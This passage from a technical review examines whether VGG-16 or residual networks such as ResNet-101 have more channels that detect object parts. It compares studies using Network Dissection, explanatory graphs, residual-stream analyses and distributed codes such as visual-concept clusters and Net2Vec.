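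The wide layer has twice as many part channels, but a channel picked at random from it is half as likely to match a part. The number of part channels is useful for finding a channel for wheels, though the number of different parts matched is more useful. Whether a network's channels are typically part detectors depends on the share of channels that match a part.

Network Dissection's ratio is in the fifth row of the table, not the third, and it puts wide layers at a disadvantage. Broden has 234 part labels, so even if every label had a matching channel, the ratio for parts could reach only 234/2,048 = 11% in ResNet-152, compared with 234/512 = 46% in VGG-16. Duplicate channels also lower the ratio. Adding three copies of every channel to the narrow layer would give 160 matching channels out of 2,048, the same 7.8% as before. But those channels would still match only 30 different parts, so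 the ratio would fall from 5.9% to 1.5%.

The count is biased in the opposite direction, towards wide layers, as the widened AlexNet showed. Having more channels for a concept also does not mean that those channels detect it better. Among the object classes in ResNet-152, Zhou and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.08 between the number of channels that detected a class and the average IoU of those channels.

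The last row of the table is probably the fairest single figure, because both layers have the same number of chances there. The published comparison of VGG-16 and ResNet-152 doesn't include such a figure.

### Splitting one channel into several parts

A channel that responds to both the head and the neck of a horse fails a test for either part, but the two responses may still be separable. *Explanatory Graphs for CNNs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2018) presents a method for separating them and tests it on VGG-16, ResNet-50 and ResNet-152. The method needs no part labels and turns each channel into a set of nodes, each meant to represent one part.

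The method treats a channel map as a scatter of points, in which cells with higher activation have more points. Each node of the channel has an expected position and accounts for the points near it. An extra node accounts for points that fit none of the others, such as responses to the background. This is a mixture model, a standard way of describing points as several overlapping clusters.

In the top layer, a node expects its part at a fixed position in the cropped photograph, with some spread around it. In lower layers, the expected position moves with the object. Each node V has links to 15 nodes in the layer above. If a linked node V′ has the usual position μ_V′ and the method has found it at p_V′ in the current photograph, then V should appear at

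p_V′ + μ_V − μ_V′.

Suppose V is usually at (130, 90) and the linked node at (110, 60), so V is usually 20 pixels to the right of the linked node and 30 pixels below it. In a photograph where the linked node is at (90, 70), V should be near (110, 100). If the channel has one peak at (112, 98) and another at (40, 180), the first fits V's expected position and the second probably belongs to another node or to the background.

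Each of a node's 15 linked nodes gives a Gaussian centred on its prediction of that node's position, and the method multiplies these Gaussians and takes the fifteenth root. In each of 20 rounds, it divides the activations among the nodes, then adjusts the nodes' usual positions and chooses the links that best explain the activations. For a new photograph, it assigns each node to the cell with the highest product of activation and fit to the expected position.

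The researchers started from networks trained on ImageNet and fine-tuned each one in the same way, to tell cropped photographs of one animal category from background images. The layers were less well matched:

| | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 and ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|
| Layers used | 9th, 10th, 12th and 13th convolutional layers | last suitable layer on each of the 28×28, 14×14 and 7×7 grids |
| Channels per layer | 512 | 128, 256 and 512 |
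| Nodes per channel | 40, 40, 20 and 20 | 40, 20 and 10 |
| Nodes in total | 61,440 | 15,360 |

The channel numbers for the ResNets come from layers inside the residual blocks, so these results concern what a block computes before the addition, not the feature maps it outputs.

### What raters and landmarks showed

Zhang and colleagues evaluated the nodes in two ways, both using networks for the bird dataset CUB-200-2011. In the first, raters judged how consistently a node picked out the same part. For each node, the team ranked the photographs by the node's score and kept the top ones that made up about 30% of the total score. Raters then counted how many of these showed the same part, and that share is the node's purity. For example, if a node's scores total 200 and the six highest total 60, raters see six photographs. If five of them show the head, the node's purity is 83%.

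Raters also judged the ordinary channels, once using all the activity in the map and once using only its highest peak. The researchers reported that the nodes corresponded to explicit parts, while ordinary channels mixed several things. This supports the idea that many channels contain separable part responses. The purity ratings would be a poor basis for ranking the networks because they used the second layer of each graph, which is on a 28×28 grid in VGG-16 and a 14×14 grid in the ResNets.

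The second evaluation measured location instability with three landmarks: the bird's labelled head, back and tail. The score is the average standard deviation of a node's distances to them, as fractions of the image diagonal:

(√var(d_head) + √var(d_back) + √var(d_tail)) / 3.

If the three standard deviations are 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04, the instability is 0.03. Using three landmarks matters because a peak that circled the head would stay at a constant distance from it but not from the tail. Even a perfect part detector would score above zero, since the distances change when a bird turns or bends. The team measured instability for the 500 highest-scoring nodes and the 500 channels with the strongest activations, using the 20 photographs that produced the strongest response in each.

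| Network | Ordinary channels | Nodes | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.1398 | 0.0638 | 54% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.1328 | 0.0848 | 36% |
| ResNet-152 | 0.1346 | 0.0858 | 36% |

The peaks of ordinary channels are almost equally steady in the three networks. On a 224×224 image, their instability is about 44 pixels in VGG-16, 42 in ResNet-50 and 43 in ResNet-152. VGG-16's peaks are, if anything, slightly less steady, which is evidence against the view that its single channels follow parts more closely than those in residual networks.

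The order of the networks is reversed for the nodes, with about 20 pixels for VGG-16 and 27 for both ResNets. VGG-16's channels may mix as many things as the ResNets' do, but in a way that is easier to separate. The difference could also come from how the nodes were selected. The 500 highest-scoring nodes are 0.8% of VGG-16's nodes and 3.3% of those in a ResNet, so the selection was four times as strict for VGG-16. If high-scoring nodes tend to be steady, the stricter selection alone would favour VGG-16.

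The coarser grid in the last ResNet layer is probably a smaller factor. Rounding a position to the middle of a cell adds an error with a standard deviation of about 5 pixels at stride 16 and 9 pixels at stride 32. Going from stride 16 to stride 32 would raise an instability of 20 pixels to only about 22.

Some of the reduction in all three networks comes from the method itself, because a node can use only a peak that fits its expected position, while an ordinary channel must use its highest peak, wherever it falls. The comparison also has no control that always guesses the usual position. A separate test gives some reassurance. When Zhang and colleagues combined nodes to locate a named part from very few labelled photographs, the average error on the bird photographs was 0.086, compared with 0.233 for Simon and colleagues' 2014 method of choosing channels. On six animals from PASCAL-Part,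 the errors were 0.177 and 0.260, although the older method did better on cows.

Fine-tuning is another reason these figures may not apply to standard classifiers. When Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned AlexNet from ImageNet to scenes, only 139 of the 256 channels in its last convolutional layer kept their label. Turning a 1,000-class classifier into a bird detector is a different change, but it could alter the channels as much.

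### Ordinary channels and shuffled maps

Shen and colleagues compared their modified networks with ordinary versions of VGG-16, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50. Their score looks at how a channel's active pixels are distributed over the labelled regions. For a cat, there are four: head, torso with tail, legs with paws, and background. If P_j is the share of the active pixels that falls on region j, the channel's inconsistency is the entropy

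H = −Σ P_j log P_j.

A channel that is active only on heads has an inconsistency of 0. If 70% of its activity falls on the head and 10% on each of the other three regions, the value is 0.94. If the activity is spread evenly over all four, the value is 1.39, the maximum. The score depends on the threshold for counting activity, so the team varied the threshold and compared the networks at equal diversity, the share of image pixels that at least 20% of the channels cover.

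The baseline shuffles the channel maps between photographs, so the map for one cat is scored against the outlines of another. A shuffled map can match a part only because the part tends to be in the same place across photographs. The ordinary networks scored close to this baseline. Shen and colleagues conclude that these networks' channels were not significantly more consistent than random ones, and they do not rank VGG-16 against the ResNets.

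This result gives reason to doubt the location scores, which had no such control, but it doesn't show that part detectors are absent. The score averages all channels, so if 7% of them respond to parts, as the human judges found in AlexNet, the other 93% dominate the average. A good torso detector also scores little better than its shuffled version when torsos always fill the middle of the picture.

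The networks also differed from the usual ImageNet classifiers. The earlier layers started from ImageNet weights, but the team gave the measured layer and all later layers new random weights and trained them for the task, often telling a single animal from other images. The channels under test were therefore never trained to tell 1,000 classes apart. The team also added batch normalisation to VGG-16, which makes it a better match for the ResNets but different from the original.

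### Two ResNet-50s with different training

More recent work uses another network, rather than outlines of parts, to label channels. In *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025) collect the images that activate a channel most strongly, usually 30, and crop each to the region that matters for the channel. They pass the crops through CLIP, a network trained to give similar vectors to an image and a text that describes it, and average the resulting vectors to represent the channel. A label's score is the similarity between the channel's vector and the label's vector, minus the similarity between the channel's vector and the vector of an empty text. For example, similarities of 0.27 and 0.22 give a score of 0.05. The channel receives the label with the highest score if that score is at least 0.025.

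The labels belong to groups such as colours, animals, objects, animal parts and object parts, and the team compared each group's share of the channels in the last layers of several ImageNet classifiers. Two were ResNet-50 networks with the same architecture and number of channels. One was trained for 90 epochs, or passes through the training photographs, and the other, ResNet50v2, for 600. ResNet50v2 had a smaller share of channels for animal parts and a larger share for whole animals. Of its 2,048 channels, 146 were labelled "dog".

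The Komondor, a dog with a white coat like a mop, is an example that suggests why. The ResNet-50 with less training had a channel for mop-like texture, which it used for both the dog and actual mops, while ResNet50v2 had a channel specific to the dog. Longer training seems to shift last-layer channels from features shared by several classes to features of a single class. Wheels and legs are shared features, so part channels could become rarer while the network becomes a better classifier.

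This comparison holds the architecture fixed. If the training recipe alone changes the share of part channels, a difference between an old VGG-16 and a recently trained ResNet-101 could also come from the recipe. VGG-16 had a larger share of high-level concepts than the shallower VGG-13, so depth or accuracy may also matter within a family.

The shares of channels labelled as parts should be read with some caution, because the list of animal parts includes "fur", "skin" and "plumage". PASCAL-Part does not outline these as parts, and they could equally be classed as textures. The labels are also based only on the images that activate each channel most strongly.

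Dreyer and colleagues compared networks by matching each channel in one with the most similar channel in another. By this measure, the last layers of ResNet-50 and a VGG-16 with batch normalisation were more alike than those of ResNet-50 and ResNet-34, or those of VGG-16 and VGG-13. This suggests that shortcut connections don't divide the networks into two sharply different kinds. However, width also affects the measure, because a channel is more likely to have a close match among ResNet-50's 2,048 channels than among ResNet-34's 512.

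### A direct comparison that does not test parts

The same work contains a rare comparison of VGG-16 with ResNet-101 itself. The ResNet-101 uses v2 weights, the newer of two sets that PyTorch supplies. The comparison tests how well labels fit the first 200 channels of each network's last layer. One label set comes from PACO, a dataset of everyday objects with outlines of their parts. Its 531 labels include "mug handle", but also colours and other attributes.

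For every label, the team generated 40 images with Stable Diffusion, a program that makes pictures from text, and measured each channel's average response to them. An assigned label's score is where its average response falls between the channel's lowest and highest averages across all labels, on a scale from 0 to 1. If a channel's averages range from 2 to 10 and the assigned label's average is 8, the score is (8 − 2)/(10 − 2) = 0.75.

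Besides SemanticLens, the team tested INVERT, the labelling method based on AUC, and CLIP-Dissect, which compares a channel's activity over many images with how closely CLIP matches those images to a label.

| Source of the label | VGG-16, PACO | ResNet-101, PACO | VGG-16, Broden | ResNet-101, Broden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| chosen at random | 0.240 | 0.141 | 0.196 | 0.092 |
| INVERT | 0.382 | 0.280 | 0.465 | 0.438 |
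| CLIP-Dissect | 0.476 | 0.485 | 0.493 | 0.588 |
| SemanticLens | 0.508 | 0.508 | 0.394 | 0.551 |

With PACO's labels, SemanticLens gives the two networks the same score, but they differ in the first row. A random label produces a response 24% of the way up the scale in VGG-16 but only 14% in ResNet-101, so the average ResNet-101 channel responds strongly to fewer labels. This fits Dreyer and colleagues' wider finding that VGG-16 has several polysemantic channels, while wide, accurate networks tend to have more specialised ones.

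But a specialised channel may not correspond to an object part. An image generated from "mug handle" usually shows the whole mug, so a channel for mugs can score as well as a channel for handles. The table is therefore not evidence that either network's channels correspond more closely to parts.

ResNet-101's channels were also more redundant, meaning that many had a close counterpart in the same layer. As the example of copied channels shows, redundancy lowers the ratio of unique detectors without making any channel less part-like. This could explain some of VGG-16's lead in Network Dissection's ratio, although that comparison used ResNet-152.

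### Is VGG-16 more part-like?

Two results favour VGG-16. It has more unique detectors per channel than ResNet-152, and its channels split into steadier nodes than those of ResNet-50 and ResNet-152. However, the first result counts detectors for all concepts, not just object parts, and measuring per channel favours layers with fewer channels. The second result comes from a stricter selection of nodes. VGG-16's last layer also has a finer grid, which helps with small parts but does not affect what the channels respond to.

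ResNet-152 has more unique detectors than VGG-16, but that count covers all concepts, not just object parts, and favours wide layers. Ordinary ResNet channels also have slightly steadier peaks, by about two pixels. The polysemantic channels in VGG-16 are more direct evidence against VGG-16, since a channel with several unrelated meanings can't be a clean part detector, but that finding comes from comparing networks with different training.

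How much weight each comparison deserves depends on what the researchers held constant.

| Comparison | Layer | Training data | Recipe | Channels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues: VGG-16 and ResNet-152 | both last, but strides 16 and 32 | matched | unclear | 512 and 2,048 |
| Zhang and colleagues: VGG-16, ResNet-50 and ResNet-152 | several layers, different strides | matched | fine-tuning matched | 500 of each, from pools of different sizes |
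| Shen and colleagues: VGG-16 and ResNet-50 | both at stride 16 | matched | matched | average over the layer |
| Dreyer and colleagues: VGG-16 and ResNet-101 | both last, but strides 16 and 32 | matched | different | 200 of each |
| Dreyer and colleagues: two ResNet-50s | matched | matched | different | 2,048 each |

In the best-matched comparison between the families, neither did much better than shuffled maps. The two ResNet-50s are the only pair with a single known difference, and comparing them shows an effect of training, not of architecture.

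It is unproven whether VGG-16 or ResNet-101 has more part-like channels. The evidence supports only the narrower claim that VGG-16 has more distinct nameable concepts than ResNet-152 relative to the size of its last layer. A proper test for parts would train ResNet-101 and a batch-normalised VGG-16 on ImageNet several times each, using the same recipe. It would then score equal numbers of channels from VGG-16's conv5_3 and the end of ResNet-101's conv4 against the same part outlines, with shuffled maps as the baseline.

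## How residual connections affect what a channel responds to

Zhang and colleagues left residual networks out of their 2017 tests, arguing that skip connections usually mix the patterns of several channels in one map. If so, ResNet-101 should have fewer part-like channels than VGG-16, but they did not test this. The addition in a residual block can produce such a mixture, but it can also leave a channel's response unchanged or replace it.

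### One channel through two blocks

Within a stage, each channel of a block's output is

output = ReLU(input + branch),

where the input is the channel's map on entry and the branch is what the layers inside the block compute for that channel. The table follows one channel, with invented numbers, at three places in a set of photographs.

| Place | Input | Branch of block 1 | Output of block 1 | Branch of block 2 | Output of block 2 |
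|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wheel | 6 | 0 | 6 | −8 | 0 |
| dog's ear | 0 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| road | 1 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Block 1 keeps the channel's wheel response and adds an ear response, so the channel then responds to both. In block 2, the sum at the wheel is 6 − 8 = −2, which the rectifier sets to 0, so only the ear response remains. A part test would classify the channel as a wheel detector before block 1, polysemantic after block 1, and an ear detector after block 2.

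In VGG-16, channels with the same number in successive layers have no special connection. Each channel of conv5_3 is a weighted sum over 3×3 windows in all 512 channels of conv5_2, which takes 4,608 weights. A VGG layer could copy a channel by setting one weight to 1 and the other 4,607 to 0, but nothing in the architecture favours this, whereas a residual block copies all its input channels if its branch outputs zero.

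*On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* describes this contrast more exactly. In a plain network, reordering any layer's channels leaves the outputs unchanged if the next layer's weights are reordered to match. In a residual network, the same reordering has to apply to every layer that the shortcuts join. A channel number therefore identifies the same channel throughout a ResNet stage, but not across layers of VGG-16.

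*Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* (2016) deleted one block's branch at a time from a trained residual network, leaving the shortcut in place. Performance changed noticeably only when the deleted branch belonged to a block that halves the grid, and even then the effect was modest. VGG failed when it lost a layer. This suggests that a residual block usually preserves most of what later blocks need. However, a branch could still overwrite the responses of a few dozen channels without affecting accuracy much.

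### The same channel after each block

Because channels keep their positions within a stage, researchers can compare the images that activate a channel most strongly after each block. Chu, Yang and Tadinada (2017) did this for a pretrained ResNet-50 in *Visualizing Residual Networks*, a Berkeley course project, using nine images per channel. Of the four first-stage channels they picked at random, one barely changed. Another responded to slightly curved dark lines after the first block, and to loops and tighter curves later on. A third had no recognisable theme at first and then responded to parallel lines.

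In the last stage, seven of one channel's top nine images showed men in suits after the first block, and all nine did after the third. Tracing the activation back to the pixels pointed to the suit collars. In another channel, which the team chose because it was interesting, the number of top-nine images showing tandem bicycles rose from one to six to nine.

In the third block's branch, the bicycle channel responded to spokes, but at the block's output it responded to tandem bicycles. A part test could therefore count the channel as a part detector or a whole-object detector, depending on where in the block one reads the map.

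For comparison, Chu and colleagues looked for matching channels in the fourth and fifth layers of AlexNet. Few pairs shared more than one of their top nine images, and few showed such clear refinement. This fits the arithmetic, but it is weak evidence because it comes from a handful of channels and their top images, and AlexNet differs from ResNet-50 in much more than its lack of shortcuts.

### Skipping, overwriting and mixing in ResNet-18

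Longon (2024), in *Interpreting the Residual Stream of ResNet18*, measured how often each outcome occurs in ResNet-18 with PyTorch's standard ImageNet weights. For each channel, Longon generated one image that maximises the centre cell of the input map and another that maximises the centre cell of the branch. The mix ratio compares the block's output for these two images:

M = output for the input's image / output for the branch's image.

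If the outputs are 8 and 2, M is 4 and the input has mostly skipped past the branch. If they are 2 and 8, M is 0.25 and the branch has overwritten the input. A value near 1 means the channel responds to both. Longon capped M at 5.

The study covers seven of the network's eight blocks and shows the proportions as histograms, without percentages. Overwriting dominated the three blocks that halve the grid. In these blocks, the shortcut has its own convolution, so even the "input" is newly computed. The second blocks of the first three stages had a wider spread of ratios. In the network's last block, every channel was in the lowest bin (0 to 0.25).

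That last result counts against Zhang and colleagues' concern, at least for ResNet-18. Part tests often use the last block's output, and that block's strongest responses seem to come from its own branch. ResNet-101 may behave differently, especially in its third stage, where 22 blocks in a row add to the same channels.

A channel can keep its old response even when the ratio M is low. Suppose the input contributes 2 over wheels, the branch contributes 20 over ears, and neither affects the other. M is then 0.1, but the wheel response is intact. Network Dissection would probably miss the wheel response because the method keeps only the top 0.5% of a channel's activations, but later layers could still use it.

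Longon also looked for the mechanisms and found that channels that skipped had smaller weights in the branch, as expected if the branch adds little to them. The evidence that branches actively cancel the input was mixed. In the second block of the third stage, the branch tended more strongly to fall as the input rose in overwritten channels, but there was no such difference in the second blocks of the first two stages. Outright erasure, as in the wheel example, may therefore be less common than it appears from the ratios.

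### One pattern at two sizes

A residual connection can combine responses to related patterns. Longon found channels whose input responds to a small version of a pattern and whose branch responds to a larger version. If a channel's input responds to wheels 30 pixels wide and its branch to wheels 60 pixels wide, the output responds to both, which would make the channel a better wheel detector.

To pass as scale-invariant, a channel had to meet three conditions. Its mix ratio had to lie between 2/3 and 3/2. Enlarging the input's image to twice its size had to raise the branch's response, and shrinking the branch's image had to raise the input's response. A follow-up, Longon (2025), in *Naturally Computed Scale Invariance in the Residual Stream of ResNet18*, dropped the shrinking condition and reported these counts:

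| Block of ResNet-18 | Scale-invariant channels | Share of the block's channels |
|---|---|---|
| stage 1, second block | 6 | 9% |
| stage 2, first block | 2 | 1.5% |
| stage 2, second block | 23 | 18% |
| stage 3, second block | 46 | 18% |

No channels met Longon's criteria in the first block of the third stage or in either block of the fourth. The patterns Longon describes are cylinders, spots and curves rather than named object parts. The counts may include false positives, because Longon considers the criteria insufficient on their own and because the criteria rely on generated images.

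In the follow-up, Longon then tested whether the classifier uses these channels by replacing their activations with average values and comparing the loss of accuracy with the loss from replacing the same number of other channels. Relative to the other channels, the scale-invariant channels mattered more for photographs enlarged by centre crops that removed 10% to 50% of their width than for ordinary photographs. The effect was small but consistent.

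This links the channels to recognising objects at different sizes, but it doesn't show that the shortcut is necessary. An ordinary convolution could also give positive weights to channels for small and large wheels, if the previous layer has both. Longon leaves the decisive comparison, between networks trained with and without shortcuts, to future work.

### What the shortcuts carry in ResNet-50

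Fel, Béthune and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity*, studied which kinds of information travel along the shortcuts. They extracted 10,000 features from the second-to-last layer of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. A feature here is a direction in activation space, which usually combines several channels. Its complexity is

K = 1 − (1/n) Σ Iₗ,

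where n is the number of layers and Iₗ is the information about the feature that a linear readout can extract from layer l. A colour that is readable from the first block onwards gets a low score. A feature that is readable only near the end gets a high one. Sky, grass and simple lines were among the simple features, while ears, whiskers and insect legs were among the most complex.

The team compared the values of the 100 simplest and 100 most complex features with the activations on the shortcut and in the branch of every block. For the simple features, the shortcut held nearly all the information from about the third block on. For the complex features, the match grew gradually in both the shortcut and the branch.

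Part-like features such as ears therefore seem to build up over many blocks, while colours pass through almost unchanged. A colour on the shortcut could share a channel with a part, as the wheel and the ear did, or it could have its own channels. Fel and colleagues compared whole layers of activations, so their results don't show which of these happens. They also didn't remove the shortcuts, so it is unknown whether a plain network would carry simple features forward as well by copying them.

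*Residual Connections Harm Generative Representation Learning* (2024) addresses a related concern, that shortcuts carry fine detail into deep layers and make them less abstract. It multiplies the shortcut by a factor that shrinks with depth. If the same concern applies to classifiers, residual connections might lead to fewer part-like channels in late layers. But the method is designed for learning from unlabelled images, with tasks such as reconstructing pixels, and its results provide little evidence about channels in VGG-16 or ResNet-101.

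### Early layers of VGG-19 and ResNet-50

In *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks*, Cadena, Weis and colleagues (2018) compared the invariances of channels in VGG-19 and ResNet-50. For each channel, they generated a set of images that differed from one another as much as possible while keeping the average activation at least 90% of its maximum.

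Some VGG-19 channels responded to a texture, such as a grid of lines, wherever the lines fell in the receptive field, a property called phase invariance. To measure it, the team generated a texture twice as wide as the receptive field, optimised so that every crop of it would activate the channel. They then divided the average activation for the crops by that for the original set. A ratio near 1 means that the position of the pattern hardly affects the channel's response.

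ResNet-50 had almost no channels with this property, though its channels did tolerate small local deformations, as many shape-selective channels in VGG-19 do. The comparison covered layers only up to the first block of ResNet-50's second stage, where channels respond to textures and simple shapes. It shows that the two networks build on different early channels, but it does not show whether either has more channels for wheels or heads in later layers.

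The cause of the difference is also unclear, because the networks differ in depth, window sizes and normalisation as well as residual connections. Training clearly contributes to the invariance of VGG-19's channels, which were far more invariant than those of the same network with random weights.

### Networks with the shortcuts removed

Removing only the shortcuts tests their effect more directly. Kobayashi and Shouno (2020), in *Interpretation of ResNet by Visualization of Preferred Stimulus in Receptive Fields*, trained ResNet-34 and a copy without shortcuts on ImageNet. After the first pooling step, 13 channels of ResNet-34 were zero for every validation image, compared with two in the copy.

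These silent channels still affect classification in ResNet-34. When the researchers added noise to all of them, ResNet-34's classification loss rose by 1.27, while the plain network's loss hardly changed. Adding noise to only one randomly chosen silent channel raised the loss by 0.024 for ResNet-34 and by close to zero for the plain network.

Kobayashi and Shouno speculate that shortcuts make layers share channels, so that some channels stay empty at first and are used for later features. In the wheel example, a channel would enter as all zeros, and the first branch could then add an ear response to it. The noise test fits this idea but has a simpler explanation. A shortcut passes noise forward whatever the weights are. In the plain network, the weights that read an always-zero channel get no training signal, and weight decay, which steadily shrinks weights, probably brings them close to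 zero.

Style transfer redraws a photograph with the colours and brushstrokes of another picture by matching statistics of a network's channel maps. It works much better with VGG networks than with ResNets. In *Rethinking and Improving the Robustness of Image Style Transfer*, Wang, Li and Vasconcelos (2021) investigated why by removing the shortcuts from a ResNet-50 with random weights. Its pictures came much closer to VGG's. They then gave the network smaller windows in the first layer and max-pooling between stages, as in VGG, and the pictures improved a little more. Putting the shortcuts back eliminated the gains.

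To explain this, Wang and colleagues measured activations at the end of each stage for ten style images, again with random weights. They applied a softmax, which turns each activation a into a share proportional to eᵃ, and calculated the normalised entropy of the shares. An entropy of 1 means that all shares are equal, and a value near 0 means that one activation has almost the entire share. In the networks with residual connections, the highest activation rose with depth and the entropy fell. In the networks without them, the highest activation tended to fall and the entropy stayed high.

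This measure is sensitive to the overall size of the activations. Four activations of 10, 1, 1 and 1 have an entropy of about 0.003. Dividing them by ten leaves the pattern unchanged but raises the entropy to about 0.93. Low entropy in ResNets may therefore partly reflect larger activations. Wang and colleagues report that multiplying the activations by a small constant also helped style transfer. That multiplication would not change the result of a part test such as Network Dissection, because the test sets each channel's threshold from that channel's own activations.

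The team attributes the peaks to the residual sum. The input to a block is never negative, so positive branch outputs accumulate. For example, if one branch adds 3 to a value of 6 and the next adds 2, the value reaches 11. Only a large negative branch output can remove the resulting peak, and the team suggests that producing one tends to create new peaks in other channels. They call this "whack-a-mole" and illustrate it by tracking ten activations through the network for a single image. The removal experiment is strong evidence that shortcuts cause the peaks, but this explanation of how they do so is still a hypothesis.

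The peaks also appear in trained networks. *Do better ImageNet classifiers assess perceptual similarity better?* (2022) trained ResNets without shortcuts, and activation entropy rose at every depth. In ResNet-50, the activations became almost uniform.

### Fewer part channels, or different ones?

Most of the proposed effects don't predict a lower number of part-like channels.

| Proposed effect of shortcuts | Tested by changing them? | Prediction for part channels |
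|---|---|---|
| One map contains several channels' patterns (Zhang and colleagues) | no | fewer |
| Blocks keep, overwrite or mix responses (Longon) | no | different from block to block, fewer where unrelated things mix |
| One channel covers two sizes of a pattern (Longon) | no | possibly better ones |
| Simple features bypass the branches (Fel and colleagues) | no | no clear change in number |
| Early channels are less phase-invariant (Cadena and colleagues) | no, two existing architectures compared | different early channels |
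| Some early channels stay silent (Kobayashi and Shouno) | yes, in ResNet-34 | different early channels |
| Activations concentrate in a few peaks (Wang and colleagues) | yes, in ResNet-50 | different activation sizes, not necessarily different parts |

None of the experiments that removed shortcuts scored the channels against part labels. The closest experiment, in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, removed the rectifier after the addition in a ResNet-50 but kept the shortcuts. That network had fewer matching channels, but this result can't explain a difference between the families, because standard ResNets have a rectifier after the addition and VGG-16 has one after every convolution.

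The missing experiment is to train ResNet-50 with and without shortcuts and score both versions on the same part outlines. This may not be feasible for ResNet-101, since the 2022 work on perceptual similarity could train networks without shortcuts only up to 50 layers. For a fair comparison even at 50 layers, the two versions should have similar accuracy, and the test would have to account for how removing the shortcuts changes the effective receptive field.

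## Parts represented by several channels together

A network may be able to detect wheels even if none of its channels passes a test for wheels. Because a convolutional layer computes weighted sums over all the channels it receives, later layers can use any weighted sum that picks out wheels. Testing channels one at a time covers only the sums in which one weight is 1 and the rest are 0. When several channels represent a part together, researchers call the representation a distributed code.

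### Two channels that fail alone

In this invented example, both channels respond more strongly to sharper pictures.

| Place | Channel A | Channel B | A − B |
|---|---|---|---|
| wheel, blurred | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| wheel, clear | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| wheel, very sharp | 12 | 9 | 3 |
| head, blurred | 1 | 4 | −3 |
| head, clear | 5 | 8 | −3 |
| head, very sharp | 9 | 12 | −3 |

On channel A, a cut-off of 3 includes all three wheels but also two heads, while a cut-off of 10 excludes every head but misses two wheels. Channel B is an even worse wheel detector. If channel A has a weight of 1 and channel B a weight of −1, the weighted sum is 3 for every wheel and −3 for every head. A rectifier in the next layer would turn these into 3 and 0.

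Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues used a genetic algorithm to find groups of channels, but they pooled the channels' detections without subtracting one channel from another, so the groups couldn't capture this difference. Even their group test can therefore miss a part that the next layer could easily detect.

### Visual concepts: clusters of activation vectors

In *Unsupervised learning of object semantic parts from internal states of CNNs*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2015) looked for combinations of channels that represent parts, without using part labels. They took VGG-16 trained on ImageNet and read the pooling layer after its fourth block, which has 512 channels at stride 16. The 512 activations at each grid position form a vector.

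1. Crop photographs of one kind of object, such as cars, and collect activation vectors from many positions, ignoring where in the picture each came from.
2. Divide each vector by its length, so that only the relative sizes of the activations matter.
3. Group the vectors with k-means, which assigns each vector to the nearest of K centres, moves each centre to the average of its vectors, and repeats.
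4. Merge similar clusters. Starting from 512 clusters, this left 176 for cars and up to 257 for other vehicles.

The team calls each remaining cluster a visual concept. To use it as a detector, they measured the distance between the cluster's centre c and the normalised vector v at each position. A small distance counts as a strong detection. This is a weighted sum in disguise. Since v has length 1,

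‖v − c‖² = 1 + ‖c‖² − 2 Σ cₖvₖ,

so ranking positions by distance gives the same order as ranking them by a sum in which the centre's values are the weights.

Wang and colleagues compared the best cluster for each part with the best single channel. They used two sets of labels for six kinds of vehicle: the keypoints in the existing PASCAL3D+ dataset and a denser set of parts that they labelled themselves. They counted a detection as correct if its centre was close enough to the labelled position, for example within 56 pixels in crops whose shorter side was 224 pixels. The table gives mean average precision in per cent. The supervised column is for a linear classifier trained on the keypoint labels.

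| Object | Keypoints: channel | Keypoints: cluster | Keypoints: supervised | Parts: channel | Parts: cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| car | 38 | 45 | 58 | 36 | 53 |
| motorbike | 35 | 45 | 56 | 53 | 67 |
| bus | 42 | 49 | 68 | 43 | 53 |
| bicycle | 40 | 50 | 57 | 75 | 83 |
| train | 25 | 30 | 49 | 23 | 39 |
| aeroplane | 26 | 30 | 53 | 28 | 37 |

The clusters score higher in every row, by 4 to 10 points on keypoints and 8 to 17 on parts. The keypoint comparison is fairer because the part labels favor clusters of similar-looking patches. The team defined the parts itself, making each one a single visual pattern, often seen from a particular side. Some combine several things, such as "front bumper and ground".

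Some single channels performed well, which the averages do not show. For car wheels, the best channel scored 86, compared with 92 for the best cluster and 97 for the supervised classifier. For aeroplane noses, the best channel scored 41 and the best cluster only 21. The supervised classifier reached 72, so the layer held much more information about noses than either the channel or the cluster captured.

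For cars, the best detector was chosen from only 176 clusters, compared with 512 channels, so luck in that choice can't explain the clusters' higher score. With 64 clusters, the car keypoint score was still 40, compared with 38 for single channels.

When the vectors were not divided by their lengths, the score for 512 unmerged clusters fell from 48 to 35, below that of the best single channels. Wang and colleagues suggest that the activation vector's direction carries the visual information and its length does not. This resembles the invented example, where sharpness changes the size of both activations and hides the difference between wheels and heads.

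Part size and viewpoint also affected the scores. Clusters from the next block did worse on car wheels (83 instead of 92) but better on windscreens (61 instead of 51). Splitting the car photographs by viewpoint and reporting the best viewpoint for each keypoint raised the scores to 58 for channels and 67 for clusters. Some of that rise comes from picking the best of five results, but the team also saw that many clusters responded to a part only when it was seen from one side.

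Clusters are also imperfect part detectors. Many responded to two or three parts that look alike, such as a car's side window and front window. Others responded to railway tracks or to the sky behind aeroplanes. The tests also used crops of a single kind of object, so they didn't measure false alarms on anything else.

### Net2Vec: learning the weights from part outlines

In *Net2Vec*, Fong and Vedaldi (2018) used labels to learn the weights directly. They worked mainly with AlexNet trained on ImageNet, and with the 682 Broden labels that have outlines. As in Network Dissection, each channel k has a threshold Tₖ that only 0.5% of its activations exceed. At every cell, the channel therefore counts as 1 (active) or 0 (inactive), and the prediction for a label is

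M = σ(Σ wₖ · [Aₖ > Tₖ]).

Here Aₖ is the activation of channel k, the square brackets give 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns the sum into a number between 0 and 1. Cells where this number is above 0.5 belong to the predicted region.

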